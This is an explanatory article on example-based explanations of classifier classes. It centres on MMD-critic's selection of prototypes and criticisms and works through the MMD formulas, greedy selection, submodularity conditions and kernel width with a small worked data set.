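# Prototypes and Counterfactuals as Explanations of Classes: MMD-critic and Related Methods

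## What it means to explain a class by examples

Example-based explanation is a branch of explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning models understandable to people. Its methods show particular cases, such as an image, a patient's record or a loan application. Other branches offer a ranking of features, a list of rules or a simpler model that imitates the original. A layperson can look at a case without training in statistics, but what they learn from it depends on the rule used to select it, and researchers have proposed quite different rules.

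### Ways to show a 5

Handwritten digits illustrate the differences. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several classes. A digit classifier assigns a small greyscale image to one of ten classes, 0 to 9. Suppose a clerk uses one to check scanned forms and asks what it classifies as a 5.

Someone could show the clerk a few ordinary 5s, with a flat bar on top, a short upright on the left and a round belly below. These would be prototypes. A prototype is an actual data point chosen to represent a class or a whole data set. (Psychologists use the word for something else, an abstracted central tendency that a person forms from many cases and that need not match any of them.)

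A clerk learning to read handwritten digits might learn more from unusual 5s, such as one with a detached top bar, one that slants heavily, or one that could pass for an S. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, call such examples criticisms. They argue that prototypes alone rarely convey the gist of complex data, and their method, MMD-critic, selects prototypes and criticisms together. A criticism is a data point from a region that the chosen prototypes represent badly, so if a slanted 5 is added to the prototypes, other slanted 5s may stop being criticisms. A criticism need not be an error or an extreme case. In a set of dog photographs, the method picked out dogs in costumes, as Jitkrittum (2017) shows in slides that share the paper's title, and such photographs may be fairly common.

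The clerk could also watch someone change a 3 into a 5 by moving its upper stroke from the right side to the left a little at a time, stopping as soon as the classifier's output changes. The result is a counterfactual, which is a changed version of an input, or another real case, that the classifier puts in a different class. The original 3 is the query, the input whose classification we want to explain. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, describe the task as a search through the space of possible inputs, for example to find a nearby one with a different prediction. The smallest change that moves the query into another class is a minimal edit. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) gives the example of how a photograph of a bird would have to change for the model to output "cardinal" instead of "blue jay".

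Real cases can also serve as counterfactuals. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) use the nearest training example that the model assigns to another class. A query can have several counterfactuals, since there are several other classes. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) shows two for one handwritten digit, one that the classifier labels 6 and one that it labels 8.

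Papers differ in how they define a representative example. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) defines prototypes as instances that the model predicts well and criticisms as instances that it predicts badly. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for designing explanations for non-technical users, defines a typical example as one to which the model assigns the highest probability of belonging to the class. Both definitions use the model to choose the examples, which therefore may not be typical in the ordinary sense. For instance, a model might classify a 5 in heavy block strokes, like a printed numeral, with near certainty even though hardly anyone writes that way.

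### Explaining a class and explaining a case

The clerk asked what the classifier counts as a 5, which is a question about a whole class. A person whose form the classifier has misread will ask a narrower question, such as why it took this digit for a 3 and not a 5. Burkart and Huber distinguish the two kinds of explanation by what goes into them. A global explanation uses the model and a data set, while a local one uses the model, a single input and the prediction for that input. The local explanation holds only for that input and others close to it.

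Prototypes and criticisms grew out of the question of what a dataset as a whole is like. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues imagine someone who has just received a billion images and wants to know what is in them. Counterfactuals, by contrast, were first used to explain single cases. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) describe them as answers to "why not" questions. In their example, a system refuses Alice a loan because her income is $20,000, and would have accepted her at $35,000. This explanation is useful to Alice, but tells an applicant with different debts and income very little.

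Still, some counterfactuals do explain a class. Amgoud and Cooper propose a property that suits these counterfactuals, namely that every case in the class receives the same explanation. They illustrate it with a toy classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hot** | beach | beach | beach |
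| **Mild** | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| **Freezing** | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Every beach outing happens on a hot day, so "If it had not been hot, the outcome would not have been the beach" holds for all three beach cases and describes the class. The two mountain outings share neither a temperature nor an activity, so no sentence of that form covers both. Each can still be explained individually. On the mild day with the climber, any change to the temperature alone or the activity alone moves the outing elsewhere. Amgoud and Cooper prove more generally that no method can use only features shared by every member of a class, always name at least one, and answer every query.

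Handwritten 5s probably have no single feature in common. For example, it is hard to think of a pixel that has the same value in every image a classifier would assign to 5. Prototypes can still represent such a class, because several can be used together.

A prototype can also help explain a single case if someone sets it beside the query. This may be why surveys classify the same methods differently. Poché and colleagues treat prototypes as a global format, Jin and colleagues list typical examples as both global and local, and Burkart and Huber put MMD-critic in their table of local methods. The local label describes one use of the prototypes, but the global label fits their selection better, because an algorithm that picks ten 5s out of a data set has no query to work from.

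Jin and colleagues sort examples by how their features and predicted class compare with those of the query. A typical example, or prototype, has the same prediction as the query but may otherwise differ from it a great deal, while a counterfactual has similar features and a different prediction. If a model classes a person as diabetic, the typical example is a patient with the usual signs, such as high blood sugar and an abnormal haemoglobin test. The counterfactual is someone much like that person, but with lower blood sugar, whom the model classes as healthy.

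The word "class" can mean either the images that people labelled as 5s when they built the data set or the images that the classifier assigns to class 5. With a good classifier the two sets overlap almost completely, but they differ wherever it errs. Prototypes picked from the labelled images describe the human labels, while the altered 3 depends on the classifier's boundary.

### Measuring similarity

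These definitions all depend on similarity. A prototype resembles many members of its class, a criticism does not closely resemble any of the prototypes, and a counterfactual is usually similar to its query. An algorithm has to measure similarity as a number, and that number depends on how the algorithm represents the images.

The simplest way to describe an example is by its raw features. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values. To compare two images, a program subtracts one list from the other pixel by pixel, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. This requires no trained model, but it is a crude measure of similarity. If a 5 is shifted two pixels to the right, it may be farther from the original image than from a 6 in the new position.

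The alternative is to measure distance in a latent space, the numerical representation of inputs inside a trained model. A neural network turns an image into successive lists of numbers before it makes a prediction, and one of the later lists can be used in place of the pixels to compare images. Two 5s in different positions will be close together in this space if the network has learned to ignore position. Poché and colleagues report an argument by Hanawa and others that distances between raw inputs seem to reveal little about a model's internal workings and amount to an analysis of the data. Latent distances do reflect the model's workings, but they are harder to interpret. In an example that Poché and colleagues repeat, a person assumes that two red, round objects are similar because of their colour, while the model relied on their shape.

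A kernel is a function that rates the similarity of two data points. Most of the kernels discussed here fall from 1 towards 0 as the points move apart. A standard one is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance. Two identical images score 1, and the score drops to about 0.61 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.01 at distance 3. Points 10 and 30 units away both score almost 0. An image's average score against all the 5s therefore depends mostly on its close neighbours among them. A high average means that the image has many close neighbours, which gives "typical" a precise meaning. MMD-critic works with averages of this kind.

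The kernel's scores depend on the unit of distance. Nearly every score is zero if most 5s lie 10 units apart, and above 0.99 if they lie a tenth of a unit apart. In both cases the kernel cannot separate typical 5s from unusual ones, so practitioners rescale the distances first. Kim and colleagues listed the effect of the choice of kernel among the things they did not yet understand.

*Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) shows prototypes, a randomly chosen query and its counterfactual on one flat plot of handwritten 4s and 9s, where nearby points stand for similar images. The classifier is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, and the similarity scores come from the forest itself. The method needs just two prototypes, one for each digit. The counterfactual sits on the decision boundary, where the classifier's output changes. The two prototypes reach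 an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.997, from which the paper infers that criticisms may be unnecessary. That inference is doubtful, because the score shows that one 4 and one 9 are enough to tell the two digits apart, but not how much of the variety among 4s a single 4 can convey.

### The image sets

Four collections of images recur in this research. MNIST, the usual first test for image methods, contains 70,000 handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The USPS set is older and smaller. Its digits come from envelopes scanned by the United States Postal Service, and *MARGIN* (2017) gives its size as 9,298 images in 10 classes. Kim and colleagues tested MMD-critic on its raw pixels. Digits suit this work because anyone can judge whether a 5 looks normal and a few strokes separate one class from another.

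QuickDraw is a dataset of doodles from Quick, Draw!, an online game by Google in which a player sketches a named object while a neural network tries to guess it. The classes are everyday things, and people draw the same thing in very different ways, so a class may have several typical forms. Jin and colleagues describe an experiment that Cai and others ran on the game's platform with 1,150 laypeople.

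In the part of ImageNet that Kim and colleagues used, every photograph belongs to one of 1,000 categories, many as narrow as a single breed of dog. Raw pixels are a poor guide to whether two photographs show similar things, since two spaniels, one on grass and one on snow, differ at almost every pixel. Jitkrittum notes that the experiment replaced each photograph with 2,048 numbers from a trained network, so its distances are measured in a latent space.

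### Where the approaches part

Supporters of prototypes hold that a few well-chosen typical members convey a class. Kim and colleagues reply that people over-generalise from typical members and need to see exceptions as well. Supporters of counterfactuals point to people affected by a decision, who often want to know how the outcome could have been better, according to work by Byrne that Amgoud and Cooper cite. Researchers differ on whether prototypes explain a model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) credits prototypes and criticisms with explaining "a model's behavior", whereas Poché and colleagues observe that most methods select prototypes without consulting the model at all. Supporters of counterfactuals also disagree about which ones to use. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) reports that people learn better from the closest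 counterfactuals than from plausible ones, while *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites a user study by Delaney and others in which people explaining a misclassification often made larger edits, more in line with the prototypes of a class. Researchers also disagree about what an audience gains from examples. In its review of earlier experiments, *Comparables XAI* (2026) credits prototypes with better understanding and more trust, but counterfactuals with exposing a model's limitations. A further question is how a selected set of examples relates to a class summary, meaning whatever a person uses to convey or remember what a class is like, such as an image, a remembered case, a list of features or a sentence. Psychologists have rival theories of how people represent categories, and an algorithm's selection may fit one of them better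 than another.

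## The case for typical examples: how MMD-critic chooses prototypes

A person can look carefully at ten images but not at ten thousand. Supporters of prototypes argue that ten well-chosen images can give a viewer a fair idea of the rest in a minute or two. Prototypes are also real examples from the data, whereas the pixel-by-pixel average of all the handwritten 5s in a data set is a grey blur.

The easiest way to choose prototypes is at random, but *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* points out that a given data point may then have no representative near it, particularly when the data fall into several groups. In a small invented data set, class A has six members, each described by a single number, such as the slant of a handwritten 5 in degrees. Their values are 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 14, which form a group of three, a pair and an isolated member. Only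 six of the 20 ways to pick three members take one from each group, so a random draw of three misses at least one group 70% of the time.

Kim and colleagues instead choose prototypes whose distribution matches that of the data. If two thirds of the 5s are upright and one third slanted, a set of six prototypes should contain about four upright 5s and two slanted ones, so that a viewer learns which forms exist and roughly how common each is. Methods designed to put a prototype near every case, or to separate a class from its neighbours, may pick different cases.

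The idea of matching distributions is older than MMD-critic. *Super-Samples from Kernel Herding* (2012) describes a procedure that picks points one at a time so that together they approach a target distribution. Researchers still use the same measure of mismatch to shrink large data sets. In *Conditional Distribution Compression via the Kernel Conditional Mean Embedding* (2025), the small set replaces the full one in later computation, whereas Kim and colleagues wanted a small set for people to look at.

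### How MMD compares two distributions

The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which uses a kernel to compute how far apart two distributions are. A suitable kernel implicitly describes each data point by a list of features, possibly infinitely long, and the similarity it assigns to two points equals the sum of the products of their features. MMD is the straight-line distance between the average feature list of all the data and that of the prototypes.

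The kernel determines which features MMD compares. If the similarity of two numbers were their product, the only feature would be the number itself, and MMD would compare only the means. Class A has a mean of about 6.2, so the pair 3 and 9, with a mean of 6, would match it almost perfectly, and the set 2, 8 and 14, with a mean of 8, would match it less well. The kernel from the previous section, exp(−d²/2), has infinitely many features and is characteristic, which means that MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical (Pronzato, 2021, *Performance analysis of greedy algorithms for minimising a Maximum Mean Discrepancy*).

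Nobody has to write out the infinite lists. The square of a difference, (a − b)², expands to a² − 2ab + b², and the squared distance between two averages expands in the same way. Each product then turns back into a kernel score. With n data points x and m prototypes z, the result is:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/(nm)) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The 1/n² term is the average similarity between two data points, counting each point's similarity to itself, and does not depend on the prototypes. The 2/(nm) term is twice the average similarity between a data point and a prototype. It is subtracted, so prototypes in crowded regions lower the discrepancy. The 1/m² term is the average similarity between two prototypes, and it is added, so prototypes that duplicate one another raise the discrepancy.

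For class A we need only three kernel scores: 1 for a point with itself, 0.607 at distance 1 and 0.135 at distance 2. At the larger distances between the groups the scores are below 0.00001. Adding up each member's similarity to the whole class gives:

| Member | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed similarity to class A | 1.742 | 2.213 | 1.742 | 1.607 | 1.607 | 1.000 |

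These add up to 9.910, so the average similarity within the data is 9.910/36 = 0.275. If 2 is the only prototype, its average similarity to the data is 2.213/6 = 0.369 and its similarity to itself is 1. The squared MMD is therefore 0.275 − 2 × 0.369 + 1 = 0.538.

An equivalent definition of MMD is the largest difference between a function's average value under one distribution and its average under the other, across all functions in a certain family. The function that gives this difference is called the witness function, and MMD-critic later uses it to find criticisms.

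### The objective

Since the average similarity within the data is fixed, minimising the squared MMD is the same as maximising the rest of the formula with its sign reversed. Kim and colleagues call this score J. For a set S of m prototypes:

J(S) = (2/(nm)) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) − (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Jitkrittum calls the two parts relevancy and redundancy. J and the squared MMD add up to 0.275 for any choice of prototypes from class A.

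Without the redundancy part, the best set would be the points with the highest sums in the table, which are 2, then 1 and 3. These all come from the same group, so someone who saw only them would not know that the class extends beyond 3.

### Greedy selection, step by step

Finding the best set outright means scoring every possible set, and for ten prototypes out of 1,000 images there are about 2.6 × 10²³ of those. MMD-critic uses greedy selection, which builds the set one item at a time and each time adds the item that improves the score most. Ten prototypes then take fewer than 10,000 evaluations. The procedure is short:

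1. Compute the kernel score of every pair of data points, and add up each point's similarity to the data.
2. Start with an empty set.
3. For every point not yet in the set, work out what J would be if that point joined.
4. Add the point that gives the highest J.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the set has as many prototypes as the user asked for.

The table below shows the first three rounds for class A. Each column gives J for the set with the candidate added, and the winner is in bold.

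| Candidate | Alone | Joining 2 | Joining 2 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.419 | −0.144 | 0.150 |
| 2 | **−0.262** | – | – |
| 3 | −0.419 | −0.144 | 0.150 |
| 8 | −0.464 | **0.137** | – |
| 9 | −0.464 | 0.137 | 0.135 |
| 14 | −0.667 | 0.036 | **0.202** |

The method first picks 2, the middle of the largest group. It then picks 8. Pairing 2 with 1 would give a higher total relevance (0.659, against 0.637 for 2 and 8), but 1 is right beside 2, so the redundancy would also be higher (0.803, against 0.500). The points 8 and 9 tie to six decimal places, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Adding the second prototype reduces the squared MMD from 0.538 to 0.139. Adding 14 reduces it to 0.073 and gives all three groups a representative.

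MMD-critic can leave a group without a prototype. The set 1, 3 and 8 also scores 0.202, lower than 2, 8 and 14 by less than a millionth, yet it has no prototype near 14. In proportion to their share of the six cases, the largest group would get half of the prototypes and 14 would get a sixth. Three prototypes can't be divided that way, and J is almost the same whether 14 gets too much weight or none. A user who wants every group to be represented needs an objective that requires it.

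Greedy selection can also miss the best set because it never removes a prototype it has chosen. The fourth prototype is 1 (tied with 3), for a score of 0.221. The best set of four is 1, 3, 8 and 14, which scores 0.241, but it leaves out 2, which the algorithm chose at the start. The greedy set's score is still 92% of the best.

### Is greedy selection guaranteed to do well?

Kim and colleagues justify the greedy procedure with a theorem that Nemhauser and others published in 1978. The theorem guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score if the scoring function is normalised, monotone and submodular. Normalised means that the empty set scores 0, and monotone means that adding an item never lowers the score. *Large-scale Submodular Greedy Exemplar Selection* defines submodularity by diminishing returns, meaning that an item adds no more to the score of a larger set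 than to that of a smaller set inside it.

The proof starts with a best set of m items. Because returns diminish, at least one of these items would close 1/m or more of the gap between the current score and the best score, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After m rounds, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original, which is below 1/e, or 37%. Ji Gao adds in 2017 slides on the paper that no algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee a better result unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

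J has these properties only for some kernels. Kim and colleagues give sufficient conditions, which Szabó (2017) sets out in slides on the paper. All similarities must be non-negative. Every point must have the same similarity k* to itself, and k* must be greater than the sum of that point's similarities to all other points. The similarity between any two different points must also be at most k*/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3).

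Class A is far from meeting these conditions. With n = 6 the denominator is 273, so no two members may have a similarity above about 0.004, but neighbours such as 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.607. The summed similarity of 2 to the other members, 1.213, is also too high. J doesn't have diminishing returns on this class either, since adding 8 to the empty set lowers J by 0.464, while adding it to a set that already contains 2 raises J by 0.399.

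The limit gets stricter very quickly as the data set grows. For the 9,298 images of the USPS set, it is about one in 800 billion, and under the kernel exp(−d²/2) every two images would have to be more than seven units apart. A Gaussian kernel such as this one meets the requirement only if it is narrow enough, but DEEL's documentation for its explanation library Xplique tells users that the Gaussian kernel meets it, without mentioning width. Jitkrittum says more carefully that, for a fixed set of distinct points, some kernel width will satisfy the conditions. He then asks what happens if n is very large.

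#### The empty set

The starting point is also a problem. The calculations in this subsection apply the published formula, but they are new and are not results from Kim and colleagues' paper.

In class A, the best single prototype scores −0.262, while the empty set scores 0. Adding a prototype lowers the score, so J is not monotone. The inequality in the theorem also fails, because 63% of −0.262 is −0.166, which is higher than the best possible score with exactly one prototype. The same happens whenever the best score is negative. If the user allows at most one prototype, the best choice is the empty set, with a score of 0, and the greedy choice scores below that too.

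The cause is a convention for the empty set, which has no distribution for MMD to compare. To normalise J, the proof sets both of its terms to zero for the empty set, which amounts to giving it a squared MMD of 0.275. A single prototype at 2 puts all its weight on one point and has a worse squared MMD, 0.538. In general, if k* is 1, the first prototype scores below zero whenever its average similarity to the data, itself included, is under one half.

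Tightening the kernel until it meets the published conditions makes this worse. The similarities between different points are then nearly zero, so J is almost exactly 2/n − 1/m, which is negative for every set with fewer than half of the data points. Ten prototypes for 1,000 images would score about −0.098. So when the conditions hold, the 63% guarantee fails for any summary short enough to be useful.

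The proof as Szabó presents it divides by a quantity that it assumes to be positive, but that quantity is zero for the empty set. The argument can be repaired for non-empty sets. Under the same conditions, J is monotone and submodular among all sets that contain the first prototype, so later picks achieve at least 63% of the best improvement still available after the first one. This guarantee is weaker because it doesn't cover whether the first pick was a good one, and it still requires the very narrow kernel.

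#### Other grounds for trusting the procedure

The difficulty with submodularity was documented before MMD-critic. *Optimally-Weighted Herding is Bayesian Quadrature* (2012) notes that the MMD errors of two related selection methods do not satisfy all the conditions for submodularity. One of these methods, sequential Bayesian quadrature, recalculates the best weight for every chosen point after each pick. It satisfies an approximate version of the conditions, but the paper calls the resulting guarantee very weak. Kim and colleagues listed weaker conditions on the kernel as future work. ProtoDash, a later method, avoids the problem with the empty set by giving each prototype a weight, which can be less than 1.

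Pronzato gives a better defence of greedy selection that does not rely on submodularity. He bounds the MMD directly and shows that, for several greedy methods, it shrinks at least as fast as 1/m as the number of chosen points m grows. For points with equal weights, he needs one extra assumption about the candidates, which holds automatically if they are the data set itself. Unlike MMD-critic's greedy rule, his can choose the same point twice, so the bound does not carry over exactly. He also suspects from his numerical examples that the bounds are too pessimistic.

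*Geometric Rates of Convergence for Kernel-based Sampling Algorithms* (2019) compares the best possible selection with two methods that weight their points. Both methods come close to the best selection's performance with only a few more points. These methods are relatives of MMD-critic, but the results, together with the 92% in class A, make it plausible that greedy selection usually works well, and the 1 − 1/e theorem adds little further support.

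### Kernel width

The kernel exp(−d²/2) is the case w = 1 of the general form exp(−d²/(2w²)), where w is the width. Doubling w has the same effect as halving all the distances. The table shows how the first prototype of class A depends on w.

| Width w | First prototype | Its score J | Lead over the worst candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 2 | −0.665 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.262 | 0.404 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.362 | 0.604 |
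| 20 | 8 | 0.940 | 0.130 |

At a width of 0.29, the kernel meets the published conditions for submodularity but gives candidates nearly the same score. The scores for members 2 and 14 differ by only 0.002, although 2 has a close neighbour on each side and 14 has none. As the kernel widens, the first prototype moves from the middle of the largest group towards the mean of the whole class. At a width of 20, the first prototype is 8, the member nearest to the mean of 6.2.

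Each of these answers fits some sense of "typical". A narrow kernel favours the most common form, and a wide one favours a compromise between the forms. If most people write their 5s upright and some slant them heavily, a wide kernel might give as its single prototype a mildly slanted 5 that few people write. J does not determine which answer is right. If the prototypes are to serve as a classifier, a developer can try several widths and keep the one with the fewest errors on held-out data. Someone who only wants to know what the data are like has no such test, so it seems sensible to look at the prototypes under two or three widths before relying on them.

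The right kernel width depends on the choice of distance. Moving from pixels to a latent space changes all the distances, so a width chosen for pixels will usually be wrong for the latent space.

### How many prototypes

The user sets the number of prototypes. For class A the squared MMD falls as follows:

| Prototypes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared MMD | 0.538 | 0.139 | 0.073 | 0.054 | 0.028 | 0 |

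A common rule of thumb is to stop adding prototypes where such a curve flattens, which here would be after two or three. Using all six members as prototypes reduces the discrepancy to zero but no longer summarizes the data. Curves for real data sets rarely have such a clear bend, and viewers may not be willing to look at as many prototypes as the rule suggests.

Greedy selection makes it less risky to choose the number of prototypes. Pronzato points out that with methods of this type, a user can add points until the match is good enough, without fixing the number in advance. The first five prototypes are also the first five of any longer list, so a viewer who asks for more keeps the ones already seen. With k-medoids, a clustering method that picks actual data points as the centres of a fixed number of groups, asking for six centres instead of five may change all of them.

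### Global and local kernels

The class A example involves only one class, but a data set like USPS contains ten. Kim and colleagues tried two kernels for handling multiple classes. The "global" kernel ignores the labels and compares every image with every other. A 4 with a closed top may then count as very similar to a 9, so a 9 among the prototypes makes the 4 partly redundant. The "local" kernel sets the similarity of two images to zero if their labels differ, so a 9 cannot make a 4 redundant, however alike they look.

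The global kernel suits someone who wants to know what is in a set of unlabelled images, while the local kernel suits someone who wants to know what each class looks like, including the forms it shares with other classes. Even with the local kernel, all ten classes share one total number of prototypes, so a class with many similar members can get more or fewer than a tenth of them. To guarantee each digit the same number, a user would have to run the selection separately for each class.

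Neither kernel involves a classifier. The labels in the local kernel come from the data set, although a user could substitute a model's predictions.

### The USPS test

In 2016, Kim and colleagues tested the prototypes, without the criticisms, by using them in a nearest-prototype classifier, which gives each new image the label of the prototype most similar to it. If a small set of prototypes represents the digits well, few test images should be closest to a prototype of the wrong digit.

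The comparison used a Gaussian kernel. The rivals were k-medoids and a method by Bien and Tibshirani. In *ProtoSelect on Adult Census and CIFAR10*, the software company Seldon explains that Bien and Tibshirani's method selects a set of prototypes for each class and is meant to provide both a condensed view of the data and an interpretable model.

Kim and colleagues plotted the error rate against the number of prototypes, up to about 4,000, and described MMD-critic's results as comparable to or better than its rivals'. The global kernel did slightly better than the local one. The error fell especially fast over the first few prototypes, which they took as a sign that the method suits quick summaries. A reviewer of their paper likewise saw the local version's advantage over the rivals mainly below 1,000 prototypes.

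The local kernel needs a test image's label to compute the image's similarity to a prototype, but the classifier is supposed to predict that label. With that label, every image would match only prototypes of its own digit, and accuracy would be perfect. Another reviewer noticed that the kernel seemed to require the test labels and suggested calling the result an upper limit. The published paper explains in a footnote that the authors used the local kernel to choose the prototypes but the global one to classify test images.

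The result is respectable, given that the global form of MMD-critic chooses prototypes without using labels. Bien and Tibshirani's method uses labels and gained no clear advantage from them. But the test provides little evidence about how well the prototypes work as explanations. A set of 4,000 prototypes is more than 40% of the USPS images, too many for anyone to look through, so only the far left of the plot is relevant to what a person could use. Low error also shows only that the prototypes distinguish the digits, as with the random forest's 4s and 9s. A third reviewer thought that the selection of prototypes did not differ in kind from many earlier distance-based methods, which is hard to dispute on the USPS evidence alone.

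Kim and colleagues also printed a random sample of the selected digits and, in their own judgment, the prototypes captured many of the common ways of writing each digit. Their evidence from other people comes from a small pilot study with photographs of animals, in which they compared prototypes alone with prototypes plus criticisms.

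## The case for showing exceptions: criticisms

Class A has a member at 14, but someone who has seen only its prototypes, 2 and 8, might conclude that nobody slants a 5 by more than about ten degrees. Teachers face the same difficulty. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) notes that someone teaching what a mammal is could show dogs and cats, which are typical, or bats and whales, which mark the extremes. A child who had seen only dogs and cats might assume that all mammals have four legs.

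In their conference talk, Kim and colleagues justify explaining data through examples by citing research on firefighters and others who handle complex decisions by recalling earlier cases. They also cite work suggesting that people over-generalise from the cases they know, so they want viewers to see exceptions as well as typical cases ("majorities + minorities"). This research is general, and only an experiment could show whether people over-generalise from MMD-critic's prototypes in particular.

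### Where the idea comes from

The word "criticism" comes from statistics. After fitting a model to data, a careful statistician looks for ways the data contradict it, for example by simulating new data from the model and comparing the largest simulated value with the largest real one. Choosing which quantity to compare takes expertise. *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* (Lloyd and Ghahramani, 2015) avoids that choice by using MMD, whose witness function shows where the real and simulated data differ most.

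They first tried it on 66 measurements that Simon Newcomb made to determine the speed of light. They fitted a normal distribution, drew 1,000 simulated measurements from it and found that these differed clearly from the real ones (p < 0.001). The witness function showed that the fitted curve put too few values in the centre and too many on either side.

They then examined neural networks that generate handwritten digits. For each digit, they found the points where the witness function was most extreme and displayed the images closest to them. One kind of network sometimes drew a 0 when it should have drawn a 7, or a 5 in place of an 8. Another produced "ghosted" digits, whose strokes faded in and out.

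Kim and colleagues adapt this procedure by treating the set of prototypes as a very simple model of the data. The criticisms are the data points where that model fits worst.

Readers may take "model" here to mean the classifier, but MMD-critic selects criticisms without using a classifier, so a criticism may be an image of a 5 that every classifier labels correctly. A reviewer for NIPS (now NeurIPS), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, nonetheless summarised MMD-critic as a way to find examples on which a model performs badly. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* defines criticisms in the same way.

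### The witness function

For n data points x₁ to xₙ and m prototypes z₁ to zₘ, the witness function at a point x is:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ)

This is the average similarity of x to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A positive value means that the prototypes under-represent the region around x, a negative value means that they over-represent it, and a value near zero means that they represent it about right. Lloyd and Ghahramani's plots use the opposite sign, so their peaks show where the model over-represents the data. As Szabó shows, the witness function is actually this difference divided by the MMD, but the division rescales every value equally and doesn't change their order.

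With 2 and 8 as the prototypes of class A, the values are:

| Member | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to class A | 0.290 | 0.369 | 0.290 | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.167 |
| Average similarity to the prototypes | 0.303 | 0.500 | 0.303 | 0.500 | 0.303 | 0.000 |
| Witness function | −0.013 | −0.131 | −0.013 | −0.232 | −0.036 | 0.167 |

MMD-critic selects 14 as the criticism because its witness function value is the largest in absolute terms among the members that are not prototypes. No prototype is near 14, and its average similarity to the class comes entirely from its similarity to itself, which is one of the six terms in the average. The members 1, 3 and 9 each have a prototype next to them, so their values are close to zero.

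The witness function averages −0.043 over the class and −0.182 over the two prototypes. The difference, 0.139, is the squared MMD from the previous section.

### Choosing several criticisms

If MMD-critic simply took the points with the largest absolute values, it might pick several near-copies from the same neglected region. The score for a set of criticisms C therefore has a second term, which rewards variety:

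Σ |f(x)| + log det K

The sum runs over the criticisms in C. K is the table of kernel scores between them, and det K is its determinant. For two criticisms with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². If s is 0, the determinant is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so there is no penalty. Neighbours such as 8 and 9 have a similarity of 0.607, which gives a logarithm of −0.459. For two identical images the logarithm is minus infinity, which rules out duplicates.

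Jitkrittum asks what would happen without this term. Suppose that 2 is the only prototype of class A. The witness function is then 0.268 at both 8 and 9, and 0.167 at 14. Once 8 is a criticism, adding 9 would change the score by 0.268 − 0.459 = −0.191, while adding 14 would raise it by the full 0.167. The method therefore selects 14, and the viewer sees two neglected groups. Without the term, it would select 9 before 14, and the viewer would see the same group twice.

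MMD-critic chooses criticisms greedily, as it does prototypes. Kim and colleagues describe the score as submodular, but it isn't monotone. With prototypes 2 and 8, the first three criticisms are 14, 9 and 1 (tied with 3). Adding 3 would gain 0.013 from the witness function but lose 0.018 because 3 resembles 1, so the score would fall. The 63% theorem therefore doesn't apply here as it stands.

### How the number of prototypes changes the criticisms

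The witness function depends on the prototypes, so each new prototype changes its value everywhere. The table shows the values the published formula gives for class A as the greedy procedure adds prototypes.

| Prototypes | First criticism | Witness function there |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 or 3 | −0.316 |
| 2, 8 | 14 | 0.167 |
| 2, 8, 14 | 1 or 3 | 0.088 |
| 2, 8, 14, 1 | 9 | 0.116 |

The 5 at 14 is a criticism when the user allows two prototypes, but the same 5 becomes a prototype when the user allows three. With three prototypes, the criticism comes from the largest group in the class, which is now under-represented because it has half of the members but only a third of the prototypes.

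With a single prototype, the criticism is right beside it, even though 8, 9 and 14 have no prototype near them. The prototype has all the weight, so it greatly over-represents its neighbourhood, and because of the absolute value the method counts over-representation as much as under-representation. A user who cares only about gaps could drop the absolute value and look for the largest positive value, which would give 8 or 9. That would be a sensible way to find exceptions, but it departs from the published method.

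A viewer who takes "criticism" to mean "unusual 5" would therefore misread three of the four rows. Showing criticisms beside the prototypes and stating how many prototypes the user asked for helps prevent this. In their talk, Kim and colleagues left rules for choosing the numbers of prototypes and criticisms to future work. ProtoDash treats its low-weight prototypes as criticisms, which makes the distinction between the two a matter of degree.

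### What a criticism may turn out to be

A criticism could be one member of a subgroup that has no prototype nearby. In a large data set, the witness function has a higher value for members of such groups than for isolated oddities. An image with no close neighbours and no prototype nearby has a value of 1/n, which is 0.001 in a set of 1,000. If 50 nearly identical images have no prototype near them, each has a value of about 0.05. Lloyd and Ghahramani saw a similar effect in Newcomb's measurements. When they refitted the normal curve without the two outliers, the test no longer detected a problem (p of about 0.5), although the new curve fit those outliers very badly. They write that the test finds "dense" discrepancies with their kernel, and they defend this as a necessary trade-off for a test sensitive enough to be useful.

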